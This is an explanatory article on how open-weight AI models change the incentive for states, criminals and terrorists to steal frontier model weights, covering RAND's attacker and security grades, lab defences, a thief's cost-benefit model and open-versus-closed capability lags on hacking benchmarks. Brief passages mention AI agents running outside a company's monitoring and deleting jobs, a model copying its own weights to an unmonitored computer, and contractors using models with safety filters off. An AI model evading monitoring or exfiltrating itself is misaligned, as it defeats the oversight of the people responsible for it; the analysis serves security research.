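# How open-weight AI models change the incentive to steal frontier models: states, criminals and terrorists

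## Model weights, open and closed, and who is able to steal them

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of numbers called weights. Its developer sets them by training, which means running the model on enormous amounts of text and adjusting the weights until the output improves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet. Others, many of them Chinese, publish theirs for anyone to download. For several years governments and security researchers have expected spies and criminals to try to steal the secret ones. How much a thief would gain from them depends partly on how good the free models are, and people disagree about this.

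Dave Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* considers a thief who steals a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) and sells it to another government. Banerjee guesses that some states might pay $100 million or more, but he doubts it because, if open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, are only a couple of months behind, the stolen weights "aren't that valuable on the margin". This argument depends on the gap being that short, and it concerns resale, which is one of several motives he discusses. Banerjee calls the post hastily written, and he does see "decent value" in stealing a model that its developer has not yet released.

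Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, is far more worried. In letters to five AI companies dated 30 September 2026, which Reuters reported, he warned that theft by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity and that theft by China could erase America's lead.

A buyer who can download nearly the same model for free won't pay much for the original, but the original might have the one ability a particular thief lacks. The incentive to steal depends on the marginal value of theft, which is what the stolen weights add to the most useful model the thief can get without stealing weights. That model may be a download or one available through an ordinary paid account. The lag between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it is some indication of the size of the gap between closed and open models, but a weaker indication of whether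 that gap includes dangerous abilities.

### What the holder of the weights can do

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on protecting the weights because they hold the result of everything expensive that went into the model. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids that cost, as well as the work of gathering data and doing the research. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and computing power to run the model, which it estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

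A paying customer gets much less, because requests go to the developer's computers, where the developer can read them, refuse them or close the account. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy between March 2025 and March 2026. It also looks for patterns across many requests, since a hacking campaign or a weapons project may consist of questions that each look harmless. The company wants to keep 30 days of data on its most capable models for this reason, according to a blogger's commentary on its latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

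When somebody runs their own copy of a model, the developer cannot see what they ask it or switch it off. The holder can retrain the model on material they choose and remove the developer's safeguards against misuse (refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans). Some of these run only on the developer's servers, so they are not part of the copy. RAND called unrestricted and unmonitored abuse of a stolen model "eminently feasible".

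In 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's service. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic closed the route the same day an outside tip alerted it. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access.

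Weights do not, however, contain the knowledge of how to make the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from RAND, deals with that know-how separately. It is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so a company cannot lock it in one guarded place as it can with weights. It is also very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods alone halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. Weights reveal some of the methods used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, but a thief who takes only the weights mostly gets a fixed model that becomes outdated as methods improve. A thief who can get at the weights may well get at some of the know-how too, so the distinction is less clear in practice.

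### Open, closed and restricted models

Everyone already has these powers over an open-weight model. RAND observed that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once its developer has published it, and left such models out of its study. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a controlled service. Some closed models are also restricted to selected users or the developer's own staff.

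Restrictions on a model often have little to do with its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of a single model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also had identical weights, but only invited organisations could use Mythos 5. Because the public and restricted products differ in the filters around the model, a thief who copied the weights behind the public product would also have the restricted model.

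Other models are never released. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described one called Model 2, and the company told Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, which he estimates is about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

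This matters for Banerjee's argument because "a couple of months behind" normally means behind the best released model, and a thief inside the company's network could take the unreleased one. If that model speeds up AI research, a lagging country could gain a lot from stealing it, as Banerjee himself acknowledges.

The security commentary takes the opposite view. It claims that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, is already as capable as Mythos 5, but labels this as opinion and offers no measurements. If the claim is right, restricting Mythos 5 to invited users protects little, and a thief would gain little by stealing it.

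### RAND's grades of attacker and defence

A thief may want a model's weights without being able to steal them. The usual terms for describing that ability come from a 2024 RAND study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from tricking an employee out of a password to bribery and armed break-in. They sorted attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop it.

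OC1 covers amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random and hope. OC2 covers professional hackers working alone, and capable groups that are not trying very hard at this particular target. The three higher grades matter most for frontier models:

- **OC3** is the grade of criminal syndicates and insiders. RAND has in mind roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months on a budget of up to $1 million, or a disgruntled employee. It also places well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies here.
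- **OC4** is the everyday work of leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies: around 100 people from several trades, including human intelligence and physical operations, working for about a year on up to $10 million. The most capable nations can run more than 100 such operations a year.
- **OC5** is a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states. It means something like 1,000 people whose skills run years ahead of public knowledge, spending years and up to $1 billion, with access that the state has built up over decades. Even the most advanced states do this infrequently.

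The grades describe operations, so the same state can mount attacks of different grades. China could go after a laboratory with an OC4 team this year and decide later that the target deserves an OC5 effort. The grade of attack therefore depends partly on the state's incentive, and if open models lower the value of theft, they also lower the grade of attack that a laboratory has to expect. Criminals and terrorists lack the extra capability to escalate in this way.

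RAND's OC3 grade groups insiders, syndicates and terrorists because defending against them costs about the same. RAND scored the feasibility of each method of attack for the most capable actor in the grade. A well-resourced terrorist organisation is in OC3 alongside a world-famous hacking group, but that does not mean it could do what the hacking group does.

The defences get more intrusive as the levels rise. At SL2 a company keeps weights only on servers, manages the encryption keys properly and logs sensitive access, though RAND's threat model at that level excludes insiders. SL3 adds software that lets staff work with the weights without being able to copy them freely, and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. At SL4 the company isolates the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. The limit works because a frontier model's weights run to terabytes,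 so a thief needs a long time or a fast connection to copy them out.

RAND defined security levels such as SL3 but did not audit any laboratory against them, so its report does not show which laboratories have reached them. Its scores date from 2024 and assume an average technology company with basic SL1 defences.

The scale also counts people and money, and AI may be changing what they can do. Anthropic, writing about the 832 accounts it banned, concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate the work, not in technical skill. Uplift is how much a model raises someone's chance of completing a task, compared with not having it. If a model gave a small criminal team enough uplift, the team might perform a grade higher on the scale than its headcount suggests. Banerjee thinks it very unlikely that many weak groups will gain enough this way to steal from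 an AI laboratory, and he would worry more about states even if they did.

### How well the laboratories are defended

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. This is the most recent public placement of the companies. In an account carried by Daily Sabah, Reuters said that it could not independently verify the report and that neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

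Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how well the two companies protect themselves, told the newspaper on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which is well below what defending against a state like China would require. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Rosen recommends cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly, and giving fewer employees access. These steps could slow the companies' own research, which partly explains why they have not taken them all. Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments need to work together on the problem.

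This is thin evidence by audit standards, but it fits what Anthropic conceded in August. According to the security commentary's summary of Anthropic's risk report, the company's protections aim to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The report explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets that higher bar. The commentary also counts ten listed controls, with Anthropic's caveats on six of them blacked out.

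Companies seldom exaggerate their own weaknesses, so Anthropic's concession deserves more weight than the assurances around it. It also partly explains the phrase "just below", since RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders and Anthropic excludes the sophisticated ones. The claim about every other developer deserves less weight because Anthropic cannot inspect its rivals' security. Nobody outside the company checked the document before publication. Mowshowitz points out that the trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an external review but did not.

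Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy recommends that developers across the industry meet RAND's SL4 and protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive. If the December report is accurate, Anthropic is at least one level short of its own recommendation.

The August report also makes an argument about incentives that runs counter to Banerjee's. Anthropic expects the temptation to steal weights to grow because it and other developers are closing the easier routes to the same capabilities. Customers face tighter identity checks, and fewer can use the service without leaving records. Developers are also making it harder to distil their models, which means training another model on their answers. These measures limit unsupervised access to frontier models, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive. Open models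 weaken this incentive. If an open model already meets a thief's needs, the restrictions don't affect them, so the argument applies only where the closed model can do something the open one cannot.

### Why the public knows of so few thefts

Very few thefts of model weights are publicly known, given how many people have a motive. As of 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be recalled.

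The silence could mean that the defences hold, that Banerjee is right and thieves don't bother, or that thieves have succeeded and kept quiet. Stealing weights leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice the theft. Anthropic's own monitoring has missed things. Its August report describes an episode in which AI agents working for an employee ran outside the company's automated monitoring on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. It learned of the contractors with the stolen key from an outsider's tip. Neither case involved weights, but both suggest that a careful intruder who broke nothing might stay hidden for some time.

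Thefts by states are the hardest to know about. Many national security experts told RAND's researchers that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and most intrusions by such groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model, and that 90% of such thefts would stay secret (an illustrative figure). Hearing of no theft should then lower their estimate only to about 47%. The lack of reports is not evidence that a theft has happened, either.

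The lack of public reports of a stolen frontier model is much stronger evidence against open distribution than against secret possession. Anyone who put a stolen model on the internet, or openly sold access to it, would draw the developer's attention, and Banerjee notes that a developer can train a secret passphrase into a model and later test any suspicious copy for it. So it is fairly safe to conclude that no one has been openly distributing a stolen copy of a current frontier model. The public record cannot settle whether an intelligence service has one on a private server.

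## How to work out what a stolen model adds

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of AI risks, closed models attract thieves because they cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are on average more capable than open-weight ones. The development cost is a poor guide to what a thief gains, because a group that would never have spent that money does not save it by stealing. Theft is worth more if the gap in capability between the stolen model and the best alternative is wide, lasts a long time and matters for the thief's purpose.

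### The alternatives to stealing

The easiest alternative to stealing a model is to use an open-weight one. One of the strongest is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to Moonshot's own announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model still trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but did better than the other models the company tested. People without the machines to run it can pay Moonshot $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

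A would-be thief can also become a customer of the closed model. If the developer permits what they want to do, they get the same model without having to run it, and a stolen copy would add almost nothing. For forbidden uses, they can hide their purpose, register under a false name or borrow somebody else's access, as the contractors with the key to Anthropic's service did. This works only until the developer notices, so it is unreliable for a project that takes months. Being a customer also suits few governments, because the developer can read whatever they type.

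Another alternative is distillation. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) describes a version in which the attacker sends the target model many inputs, records the outputs and trains a substitute on the pairs. RAND included distillation in its list of 38 ways to steal weights, but it counts as an alternative here because the weights never leave the developer's computers. Most of the experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of this and other attacks specific to AI was very uncertain. The attacker needs chips for training and enough access to the target to send all the inputs, and ends up with an approximation of the model.

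Finally, a government or company can train its own model. RAND reported estimates that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI work) and a rumoured 10 terabytes or more of data, on top of the research into methods. Few organisations can do this, but those that do also learn how to build the next model, which they would not learn from stolen weights.

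The best alternative to a stolen model depends on who would use it. For a company that wants cheap help with programming, that is an account with the developer. Someone who wants help with a pathogen would run into the developer's filters, so their best alternative is probably an open model.

### Banerjee's reasons for stealing, and his doubts

Banerjee's post lists seven reasons someone might steal weights. He discounts two of them so heavily that a reader asked in the comments whether they were really reasons *not* to steal.

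One way to use a stolen model is to make money by selling public access to it. Banerjee thinks a state like Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. He makes an exception for an unreleased model that offers the best performance for its price, but he expects the victim would respond by releasing its own best model and undercutting the thief. In a footnote he wonders whether corporate bureaucracy would slow that response.

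A thief may also want to learn how the laboratory does its research. Banerjee thinks the weights reveal little beyond the architecture, unless the company trained the model on internal documents or the model kept learning while in use. In those cases, a thief might get the company's secrets by asking the model. The reader who complained about the list was also doubtful, because current models don't recite the methods used to build them and those methods are probably not in their training data. But the reader thought the architecture could itself be informative, and that a thief might work out some of the training data from the weights. Neither offers evidence, but both expect the thief to learn only part of the method from the weights.

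Banerjee uses the short lag of open models to cast doubt on resale, but not on misuse, by which he means using a copy stripped of its safeguards for things like mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development. The lag matters for misuse too, because people can also strip the safeguards from an open model. A stolen model therefore helps them only if it is better at the dangerous task.

A stolen closed model may be better than open-weight models by more than general test scores suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen closed weights would pose risks similar to those of open weights, but potentially without any of the mitigations. A company that plans to publish a model can test it first and try to remove dangerous knowledge. A company that plans to keep its model closed can leave that knowledge in and rely on filters on its own servers, which would not apply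 to a stolen copy. If companies behave this way, the gap in dangerous abilities could be wider than the gap in programming or mathematics.

Besides resale and the theft of unreleased models, Banerjee lists publication by hacktivists who believe all models should be open. He thinks states would avoid this because revealing that they robbed an American company would hurt them diplomatically. The last possibility is that the model copies its own weights to an unmonitored computer, but in that case no outsider is deciding whether the theft is worthwhile.

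### A simple model of the thief's decision

The following formula is this reference's own simplification and does not come from any of the works discussed:

**Net gain = p × (monthly advantage over the best alternative, summed until the alternative catches up) − cost of the attempt − cost of getting caught**

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds. The monthly advantage is how much more useful the stolen model is than the best alternative in a given month. The cost of getting caught should already account for the chance that the thief isn't caught.

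The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the stolen model is worth 10 units a month more than the best open model when the thief gets it, and this advantage falls evenly to zero over four months as open models improve. The average advantage is 5 units a month, so the total is 20. If the attempt has a 20% chance of success, its expected value is 4 units. If the two costs together come to 5, the thief expects to lose 1 unit. If open models instead take seven months to catch up, the total is 35, the expected value is 7, and the thief expects to gain 2 units.

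| Invented case | Total advantage | Expected value at p = 0.2 | Costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models catch up in 4 months | 20 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Open models catch up in 7 months | 35 | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| 4 months, but the attempt is cheap | 20 | 4 | 1 | +3 |

With these figures, theft starts to pay when the lag passes five months. Real lags are in the same range. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026 and six to seven months in cyber capability. The five-month threshold depends on made-up costs, so these lags don't show that stealing a model pays for hacking but not for general use. But a difference of two or three months can change whether theft pays, so it matters a lot which lag applies to the thief's purpose.

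The example probably understates this sensitivity because it gives the thief the same starting advantage of 10 units in both cases. When open models are further behind, the stolen model usually starts further ahead of them. If the starting advantage grows in proportion to the lag, the seven-month case starts at 17.5 units and totals about 61, and the net gain is roughly 7 instead of 2. Under that assumption, doubling the lag makes the theft four times as valuable before costs.

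Delay reduces the value just as quickly. If open models take four months to catch up, a thief who gets the weights two months after release has half the time left and starts with half the advantage, so the total is 5 units instead of 20. RAND's example of an operation by a leading state's hackers takes about a year, longer than either lag in the table. Such an operation therefore makes more sense as a way to get into the company and take whatever model is newest by then than as a way to steal one particular model.

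The third row of the table shows why states may reach a different conclusion from criminals. RAND notes that people often estimate an attack's cost as if the attacker were starting from nothing, for example $500,000 to buy or develop a way to break into the Chrome browser. A state that already maintains hacking teams and a stock of such tools pays much less for each additional attack. RAND's feasibility scores are also for a single operation, while a state can try repeatedly. Five independent attempts with a 20% chance each would succeed at least once about 67% of the time.

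But the attempts may not be independent. Banerjee suggests that laboratories would tighten their security after a theft, so attackers might get only one chance, although he wouldn't be surprised if they got many. If security does tighten, a thief weighing the consequences of getting caught should include the loss of later opportunities.

The weakest part of the calculation is p, because there is almost no evidence to estimate it from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND's count of one or two leaked models is consistent with this, because RAND was counting leaks. It cites press reports about a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in 2024. For a thief's actual decision, the formula is more useful for showing whether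 a change raises or lowers the incentive than for producing a number.

### Three ways that value can depend on capability

In the example, a somewhat better model was worth somewhat more. Value is **gradual** in this way for much ordinary work, such as writing software or translating intercepted messages, where a better model makes fewer mistakes and needs less checking. Each new open model slightly reduces the gradual value of a stolen one.

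For other purposes only success counts. If a thief needs a model for one particular task, such as breaking into a certain kind of network, the value has a **threshold**: theft adds something only if the closed model can do the task and the open one can't. The stolen model keeps its full 10 units a month until an open model can do the task too, and then its advantage drops to zero. If that takes four months, the total is 40 units and the theft is worthwhile, with a net gain of 3. If it takes one month, the total is 10 and the thief expects to lose 3. The general lag between open and closed models is of little help in estimating when an open model will be able to do that one task.

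The two ways of counting can give different results, as a test on a simulated network attack shows. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5, about two-thirds further. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack only once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times in ten for the strongest closed models. The better model is therefore a moderate gain for someone who profits from each additional step and a large gain for someone who needs the complete attack.

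Even so, the user of the open model may cross the threshold by trying again. If each attempt has a 10% chance, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt with the best closed model. In a simulation a failed attempt only uses computing time, but in a real network it might alert the defenders. The 10% figure is also uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of under 1% or over 40%. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same results, though a thief might. The comparison is therefore fairer for theft than for paid use.

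Value can also be **relative**, meaning that it depends on the thief's position against a rival. If two hostile states both download the same open model, neither gains on the other, but a stolen model helps only the one that has it. Relative value can outlast the model's technical advantage. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast. Suppose open models already make it three times as fast (an invented figure). In four months, a country with the stolen model would do research that would have taken 20 months at the old pace, compared with 12 months for a country using the open one. It would keep the eight extra months of progress after open models caught up, so the formula, which excludes anything after that point, would understate the stolen model's value.

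Banerjee's example overstates what a thief would gain, because a model can't speed up everything and researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. The laboratory that built the model would have the same speed-up and probably a newer model before long. Stealing the model would therefore be more likely to narrow a country's gap with the leader than to put it ahead.

### What it takes to run the model

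A thief also needs machines that can hold the model. Kimi K3 is a useful guide to the scale because its size is public, unlike that of the leading closed models. Moonshot AI reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. NVIDIA (2026) lists the same figure but takes its description from Moonshot.

If each parameter takes one byte, the weights need 2.8 terabytes of memory. An NVIDIA H200, a common AI accelerator (a specialised chip), has 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill about 20 of them. All the parameters need to be in memory, even though the model uses only 104 billion of them, less than 4%, for any one token.

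Kimi K3 needs less than one byte per parameter. Moonshot trained it to work with most of its weights stored at four bits, or half a byte. Storing all of them that way would take 1.4 terabytes. The download is slightly larger, about 1.56 terabytes according to Lambda, a company that rents out AI computers. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* notes that some parts of the model stay at higher precision, which explains the difference. The file size is therefore a rough check on the parameter count. Twelve H200s could hold the model. Compression also helps a thief copy the weights out faster. At a steady 10 megabits a second, copying 1.56 terabytes takes about two weeks, compared with nearly four for the one-byte version.

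In practice Lambda uses 16 chips for one copy of the model, because each conversation also needs memory. Moonshot recommends 64 or more, but much of the benefit of that many chips is in serving many people efficiently. A thief with a handful of users could manage with 16, which is within reach of many companies and most governments. A small criminal group might find it easier to rent the machines, but the rental company would then know who was paying, or at least how they were paying.

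These costs are about the same for a stolen model and an open model of the same size, because both need the same equipment. They matter more when comparing a stolen model with a paid account, which needs no equipment. They also matter to people who could only run a model on a home computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year, so waiting may be more realistic for these people than stealing.

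Serving software is a bigger difference between open and stolen models. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026) gives ready-made commands for running the model with vLLM, a free program, on two linked machines with eight H200s each. Moonshot worked with the people who maintain such software before it published the weights. A thief gets no such help and may have to write the missing parts if the closed model has an unusual design.

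People disagree about how hard it would be to use stolen weights without knowing the model's architecture. In a forum thread, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant suggested that a thief could learn a good deal from the weight file, because it lists the blocks of numbers with their sizes and probably useful names. The thief could then try standard designs for the missing pieces and keep whichever worked best. Another participant guessed that rebuilding a model from a bare list of named blocks could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas had gone into it. That participant also recalled that getting Gemma, Google's family of open models, to run properly took a fair amount of work, even with a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code to start from.

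The same participant thought that real thieves could probably steal important parts of the code too, which fits RAND's view that the architecture is harder to protect than the weights. The very long estimates therefore apply mainly to a thief who got only the weights. These estimates are informal guesses, though, and even a well-documented model can be awkward to use. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3's output can become highly unstable if the surrounding software doesn't return the model's earlier reasoning to it, and vLLM's instructions note that the model occasionally produces commands in a format that its own software doesn't expect. A thief would have to discover quirks like these without help.

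A stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer's customers get the next version when it comes out and users of open models can download a better one a few months later. The thief can retrain the stolen model on new material or connect it to a search engine, but must steal again to keep up with the frontier. A state that wants to do so has good reason to keep the first theft secret, because the developer could close the route the state had used if it found out.

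## How far open models trail the best closed ones

In the invented example above, theft became worthwhile once open models needed more than five months to catch up. Published estimates of the real lag range from about three to about ten months. They cover different years, models and kinds of task, and some measure different things, though all are given in months.

### Two distances that people confuse

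The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at a set of hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). By that measure GLM-5.2 was four months behind.

By June, however, Opus 4.6 was no longer the best closed model at hacking. CAISI also ran ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, while two closed models from April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, scored 40.7% and 57.2%. So although GLM-5.2 was only four months behind, the best closed model scored more than two and a half times as high.

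The four-month figure measures lag, which is the age of the closed model that the open one has matched. The difference between 21.4% and 57.2% measures the capability gap between the best open and best closed models on a given day. A thief who can download GLM-5.2 has no reason to steal Opus 4.6 for hacking, but would still gain a lot from stealing Mythos Preview.

How long that gain lasts depends on when an open model will match Mythos Preview. Nobody can measure that in advance, so people use the past lag as a forecast. This works if open and closed models both improve steadily. But if a company suddenly produces a much better closed model, the capability gap widens at once while the lag stays the same, because open models still match the same older closed model they matched the day before.

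The lag also depends on when it is measured. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6 was a little over four months old. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 a month later, Opus 4.6 was more than five months old. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so an estimate made on release day gives the smallest lag. A thief deciding on a random day whether to steal a model would usually find open models further behind.

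If progress is steady enough, open models' lag in months can be converted into a capability gap. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that used 291 hacking tasks and the help of ten professional security experts. Lyptus measured each model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, with length defined as the hours an expert would need. Since 2024 that length had doubled every 5.7 months, and open models trailed by about 5.7 months, so they were one doubling behind. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of roughly three hours, so on this trend the best open model would have managed about an hour and a half.

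### General capability

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and counted the days since the last date on which the closed frontier was not clearly better. The average was the four months given in the previous section. Over the same period, the best closed model led by an average of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11).

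Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. It seems odd that a gap of that size should correspond to a lag of only four months.

Much of the explanation is how Epoch defines "clearly better". Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times, each time from a random resample of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations, even if it lost the rest. When Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

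Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, shows how much the rule matters. Epoch's best estimate of its score is 151.6, below the roughly 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. But Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so there is a fair chance that it was the better model.

Six months seems the better guess for somebody weighing a theft. Epoch's lenient rule marks when we can no longer rule out that open models have caught up, but a thief wants to know when they probably have. With the invented costs from the previous section, lengthening the lag from four months to six would turn an expected loss of 1 unit into an expected gain of 1.

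CAISI arrived at six months by another route. It assumed that each model has one ability number, θ, that each task has one difficulty number, δ, and that a model's chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On its chart scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%. GLM-5.2 scored level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025.

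A single ability score, such as Epoch's index, is useful for ranking models, but it assumes that every task ranks them in the same order. A model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at one dangerous task would get a mediocre score. Tests of a single ability can give different lags. On a test of visual reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind. The best score on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag can mean a large gap in scores.

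Epoch's earlier study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months, so by this measure open models have fallen slightly further behind. Epoch's 2026 figure stops in May, before the release of the open models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and of OpenAI's closed flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

### Hacking tests up to July 2026

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023 and published its first comparison of open and closed ones in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

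The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as taking apart an unfamiliar program or breaking into a website. AISI sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need, from technically minded people with little security knowledge (18 tasks) to experts with more than ten years in the field (eight tasks). Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older, at every level, though the result at the top level rests on only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched the five-month-old Claude Opus 4.5.

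The second kind of test is a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones", in which a model starts with a foothold in a company's network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. The "four to seven months" lag therefore applies to GLM-5.2, while DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on sustained attacks.

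AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell from the results whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The cause matters to a thief because better software around the model can help it keep track of a plan, which would be cheaper than stealing a better model, while missing skill is harder to work around.

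*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in the network-attack tests described in the previous section. GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, averaged 11. The best open result therefore improved by six steps in a month but was still well short of the closed models.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In CAISI's own assessment two weeks earlier, GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% on the same benchmark. Small differences in how testers run a benchmark can change a score by that much, so Kimi K3's 32% is comparable to the 24% but not to the 57.2% that Mythos Preview scored in the earlier assessment.

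ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The tester gives the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The model earns points for each stage it reaches. These stages range from triggering the faulty code, through reading and changing memory that should be off limits, to arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any code the attacker chooses. A model can therefore earn a fair share of the points without producing an attack that takes over the browser.

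Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. An attacker who needed to take over a browser would have got nothing from Kimi K3 in this test, although its overall score makes it look like a weaker version of the closed models. With only 41 attempts, a true success rate of up to about 7% could still produce no successes, so an attacker who kept trying might eventually have succeeded. The test does show, however, that the value of a stolen model can rise sharply at a threshold even where published scores suggest a gradual difference.

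### GLM-5.3 and the hardest part of hacking

Around the time GLM-5.2 came out, some people in the security industry thought that only closed models would be able to write working attacks for a while longer. Semgrep, a company that makes tools for finding flaws in code, had tested GLM-5.2 at spotting places where a web application forgets to check whether a user is allowed to see the record they ask for. It did slightly better than Anthropic's best model in the test, scoring 39% against 37%. But SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* quotes Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison, who thought the impressive part of Mythos was its ability to go beyond spotting flaws and turn a suspicion into a working attack. He said "nothing open-weight is close to that".

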